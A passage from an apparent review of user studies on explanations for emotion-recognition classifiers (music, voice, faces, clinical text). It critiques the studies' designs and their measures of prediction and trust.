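The listeners found the intruder in 76% of cases, compared with 25% expected by guessing. For one concept in the fourth layer, all 13 listeners found it, and their descriptions centred on genre. For another concept in the same layer, only four found it, and the descriptions had no common theme. If all 13 had guessed, there would have been about a 42% chance of at least four being right.

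The study's design partly explains that disagreement. The nine listeners who chose the wrong excerpt were describing a group that included the intruder, so their descriptions could have differed even if the concept had a clear meaning. Szojak and Praher also judged agreement by collecting terms from the answers by hand, without calculating an agreement score, and they examined these two concepts most closely. Comparing the strongest examples with the weakest also made the task easier. Listeners might find it much harder to recognise a concept at moderate strength.

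Listeners may agree on the name "genre" for a concept even if the network is responding to something else, such as distorted guitars, which are common in some genres. *Concept-Based Explanations for Music Emotion Recognition* (2025), the conference paper behind the article, reports quantitative evidence that the extracted concepts are faithful to the model. That evidence does not cover the names, which came from listeners. The concept that nobody could name may still affect the network's predictions. Leaving it out would make an explanation easier to read but less complete.

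Listeners may also disagree with a concept that a program has measured correctly. Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, explained a voice emotion classifier with six cues: shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and the proportion of pauses. People were best at hearing differences in speaking rate and shrillness, and worst with pauses and pitch range. The difficulty with pitch range matters because variation in pitch is one of the few voice properties that help to separate happy from irritated speech.

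### Predicting a voice classifier

Zhang and Lim then tested whether such cues help people predict the classifier's output. The recordings came from 24 actors who spoke fixed sentences in eight emotions. Participants heard a clip, received an explanation that left out the classifier's prediction, and divided their confidence among the possible emotions. Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people online and kept 161 after excluding those who had not played any clips.

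The study had five groups. The first received no explanation, and the second saw a coloured bar that marked the most influential moments. The third could listen to comparison recordings, in which the same actor spoke the same sentence with a different emotion. The fourth received these recordings and a description of how each cue differed, such as "higher" or "similar". The fifth received the bar, the recordings and the descriptions.

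Comparison recordings with cues improved people's answers relative to no explanation (*p* = 0.0007). The result for comparison recordings alone did not meet the study's strict threshold of 0.005 (*p* = 0.016). The coloured bar did not improve answers. Surprisingly, neither did the full combination, although participants rated it as more helpful than no explanation, so ratings alone would have overstated its benefit.

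The result for cues is encouraging but hard to interpret. No group received cues without recordings. Participants who received both did better than those who received no explanation, but this does not show that adding cues to recordings helps. Zhang and Lim also used only clips that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the correct prediction was always the actor's emotion, and participants could succeed without learning anything about the classifier.

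The comparison recordings make this more likely. Zhang and Lim had intended their system to generate them, but used real recordings because a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the generated clips. Hearing how an actor sounds when sad helps a listener judge whether another clip is sad, regardless of what the network does.

### Predicting a face classifier that is often wrong

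Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, avoided this problem by including mistakes. They recruited 280 people online and assigned 40 to each of seven conditions:

- no explanation
- LIME
- SHAP, which estimates each input feature's average influence on a prediction
- a saliency map, a heat map built from gradients
- action units in text, such as "nose wrinkled"
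- action units in a picture, with outlines around the parts of the face involved
- action units in both text and picture

Participants first studied one correct and one incorrect prediction for each of seven emotions, with the explanations for their condition. They then saw 28 new faces, four per emotion, without the classifier's predictions, half of which were wrong. For each face, they chose which emotion they thought the person was showing and which they thought the classifier would predict.

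Nahulanthran and colleagues analysed the results in two parts. One compared the four picture-only explanations and no explanation, and the other compared the three action unit formats and no explanation. The *F* statistic compares differences between groups with differences within them, and chance alone gives values around 1. The study reports no effect sizes, but they follow from *F* and its two degrees of freedom, *d*₁ and *d*₂:

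share of variance = *d*₁*F* / (*d*₁*F* + *d*₂)

This is the share of the differences between participants that goes with their condition.

| Outcome | Comparison | Test | *p* | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the person's emotion | Picture-only | *F*(4, 195) = 0.80 | 0.53 | 2% |
| Recognising the person's emotion | Action unit formats | *F*(3, 156) = 1.02 | 0.39 | 2% |
| Predicting the classifier | Picture-only | *F*(4, 195) = 2.21 | 0.07 | 4% |
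| Predicting the classifier | Action unit formats | *F*(3, 156) = 15.41 | < 0.001 | 23% |
| Appropriate trust | Picture-only | *F*(4, 195) = 11.65 | < 0.0001 | 19% |
| Appropriate trust | Action unit formats | *F*(3, 156) = 17.26 | < 0.0001 | 25% |

Explanations did not significantly change how well people recognised emotions, but those that included text about action units helped people predict the classifier's output. People predicted it better with text alone (*p* = 0.0002) or text with pictures (*p* < 0.0001) than with no explanation.

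Two of the hypotheses about prediction failed at least in part. Nahulanthran and colleagues expected pictures of action units to help more than other pictures, but found no significant difference. Their sample size gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect that accounts for about 6% of the variance, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also expected text with pictures to work better than either alone. It worked better than pictures alone (*p* = 0.0001), but they report no significant advantage over text alone. In their discussion, they nevertheless state that the combination improved on either format alone.

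The weak result for pictures fits the earlier objection to heat maps, because even an outline based on action units marks only a place on the face, while the text names the movement. However, the study has no text version of LIME or SHAP, so the text's advantage could come partly from words being easier to use than pictures. Testing a description such as "the model relied on the mouth and the left eyebrow" would help separate the effect of using words from the effect of naming a movement.

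#### How the text could give away the answer

The action unit detector received both the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer and the classifier's scores for eight emotions, so the predicted emotion could influence which movements it reported.

Suppose a detector averages its visual score for raised lip corners with the classifier's probability for "happy", and reports the movement if the average exceeds 0.5. A face in pain scores only 0.2, but the classifier wrongly gives "happy" a probability of 0.9. The average is 0.55, so the explanation lists raised lip corners. If the classifier had given "happy" a probability of 0.1, the average would have been 0.15 and the explanation would not have listed them.

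A participant who reads "lip corners raised" will probably guess correctly that the classifier predicted "happy". But the detector reported raised lip corners because the classifier predicted "happy", not the other way round. The text would then be a coded version of the answer, and guessing correctly would not show that people understood what caused the prediction.

The real detector is a trained network, and how much it relies on the emotion scores is unknown. It was at least 96% accurate on posed faces from the dataset used to train it, but in posed faces the emotion and the movements usually match. The two could differ in the misclassified test faces. A simple check would be to give the detector the emotion scores from another face and count how many reported movements change.

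Removing the emotion scores would not completely solve the problem, because the last convolutional layer also contains information about the prediction. A separate action unit program that receives only the picture would be better, but a researcher would still have to edit the face, for instance by lowering the lip corners, and rerun the classifier to find out which of the listed movements it used.

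The same team used a better arrangement in an earlier experiment, reported in *I think you need help! Here's why* (Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues, 2024). Software first detects action units, and a set of rules then derives the emotion from them, so the explanation names the inputs that the rules actually use.

Twenty people played a navigation game in which the system offered a hint when it detected a negative or surprised expression. Those who received explanations controlled the system better, had fewer collisions and trusted it more. But they had also watched a five-minute video about which expressions trigger hints and how the system recognises them, while the others knew only that it used video to detect emotions and trigger hints. The benefit may have come mostly from knowing which faces to make, and a short instruction could have taught them that.

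### Trusting the model only when it is right

The 2025 experiment counted trust as "appropriate" if participants expected the classifier to agree with their own judgement when it was right, or to disagree when it was wrong. Someone who always expected agreement would score 14 out of 28, as would someone who always expected disagreement.

All three action unit formats improved this score compared with no explanation (*p* < 0.0001), and action unit pictures also did better than LIME, SHAP and saliency maps (*p* < 0.001). Combining text and pictures did not give the expected advantage. Although people's behaviour changed, their questionnaire ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups.

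The score can mislead for a single face. Suppose the correct label is "fear", but both the participant and the classifier choose "surprise". If the participant correctly predicts the classifier's answer, the study counts this as inappropriate trust, because the participant expected agreement on a misclassified face. If another participant chooses "fear" and wrongly predicts that the classifier will choose "disgust", the study counts this as appropriate trust. The measure compares the participant's own label with the label they expect from the classifier, and doesn't test whether they would act on the classifier's answer.

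It also depends on the same guesses as the prediction test. If participants can infer the classifier's answer from the action unit text, those who recognise the emotion correctly can score well on both tests. The text could still be useful in practice, because someone who reads "lip corners raised" beside a face that is plainly not smiling has good reason to doubt the label. But showing the predicted emotion alone would allow the same comparison, so a future study should include that as a control.

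Higher trust in a model is a poor measure of success unless the study also checks whether that trust is warranted. Macchiarulo, De Carolis and colleagues (2025), in *XFERa*, showed 22 people heat maps and explanations written by the language model GPT-4. They asked how much the explanations increased confidence in the model's decisions, and 77% gave the highest rating. The study had no comparison group, and the question's wording encouraged a positive answer.

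The explanations were also bound to sound convincing. The program starts from the predicted emotion and looks only for action units associated with it in theory. If the classifier predicts "happy", the program checks for raised cheeks and lip corners, but not for the lowered brows that would suggest anger. GPT-4 then receives the predicted emotion in its instructions. Readers never see evidence against the prediction, even when it is wrong, as it was for about a third of the faces in a second set.

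Johnson and colleagues warn that explanations can increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Explanations that list only supporting evidence seem particularly likely to do this.

### Clinicians as readers

A clinician could use an explanation to decide whether to investigate a symptom further. The most relevant recent study, *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses only text and predicts the risk of psychosis instead of emotion. Its classifier reads summaries of clinical interviews, divided into 15 groups of symptoms such as ideas of guilt. The researchers asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate several explanation formats from 1 to 5.

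| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Plot of influential words | 2.18 |
| Heat map over the text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of influential symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative summary | 4.08 |
| Several narrative summaries | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Bar chart and one narrative summary | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred named symptoms and full sentences to isolated words, which supports the general case for concept-based explanations. They rated how interpretable the formats seemed and how well they matched clinical reasoning, but Fong and colleagues did not test whether any format helped people predict the classifier's output or notice its mistakes.

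The most popular formats also leave more room for error. One language model summarises the interview before it goes to the classifier, and another writes the narrative explanation. Either could omit a detail or add an interpretation, which would be hard to notice in a fluent paragraph. The bar chart is less readable but closer to the classifier's calculations.

*A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng and Chaspari, 2024) describes a study of ten students, most of them doctoral students in psychology. Three received only subtitled recordings, three also saw the model's estimated probability of depression, and four also received explanations, including highlighted spectrograms.

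In the final questionnaire, the group given explanations trusted the system more than the group given only the probability, but found it harder to use. One participant said the definition of a spectrogram was clear but "not useful", because she would need more practice to interpret one. The groups were too small for significance tests. The model's output was consistent with the depression scores of all four speakers, so the study could not distinguish justified trust from blind trust.

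Evidence on explanations that combine audio and video is even more limited. The 2023 review by Johnson and colleagues includes M²Lens, a program that shows how speech, video and words complement or contradict one another in a model's predictions. Three experts tried it, and it is meant to help developers find faults rather than to explain a label to a patient. A useful test would have patients or clinicians predict which label the model will choose for clips in which the modalities conflict, such as a smile with an angry voice.

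### Wrong explanations that pass a user test

An explanation can help people predict a model's output even if it gives the wrong cause. Suppose a classifier labels every loud voice "angry" and every quiet voice "sad", but the explanation gives pitch as the cause. In 80 of 100 clips, the voice is either loud and high-pitched or quiet and low-pitched. A participant who believes the explanation will predict 80 labels correctly, compared with about 50 by guessing. The participant may also find the explanation clear, since most people expect an angry voice to be high-pitched.

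The participant gets all of the other 20 clips wrong, which reveals the error. Researchers should therefore include many clips in which the named concept and the features that usually accompany it do not occur together, such as quiet, high-pitched voices and loud, low-pitched ones. As another control, they can give some participants explanations from a different classifier. If these participants predict the first classifier's output as well as the others do, participants probably learned about emotions in general from the explanations, and not about the first classifier.

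Users' trust can also match a classifier's accuracy without a correct explanation. With a well-calibrated confidence score, users would know when to doubt a label, but not why the classifier chose it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an experiment on skin lesions that measures how well trust matches accuracy. Participants judge 15 cases and earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, so they have no incentive to overstate or understate their trust. The experiment also varies how well the model performs on the cases they see. An emotion study could use the same design to compare a concept explanation with a confidence score.

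A researcher could test an explanation's accuracy and clarity together by asking people to predict how an edit to a clip will affect the classifier's label. Participants would hear a clip that the classifier labels "angry", read that high pitch was the reason, and predict the label after the researcher lowers the pitch without changing the loudness. The researcher would then run the classifier on the edited clip. If participants expect the label to change but it stays the same, they have understood the explanation and the explanation is wrong. If the label changes but participants did not expect it to, the explanation may be right but they have not understood it.
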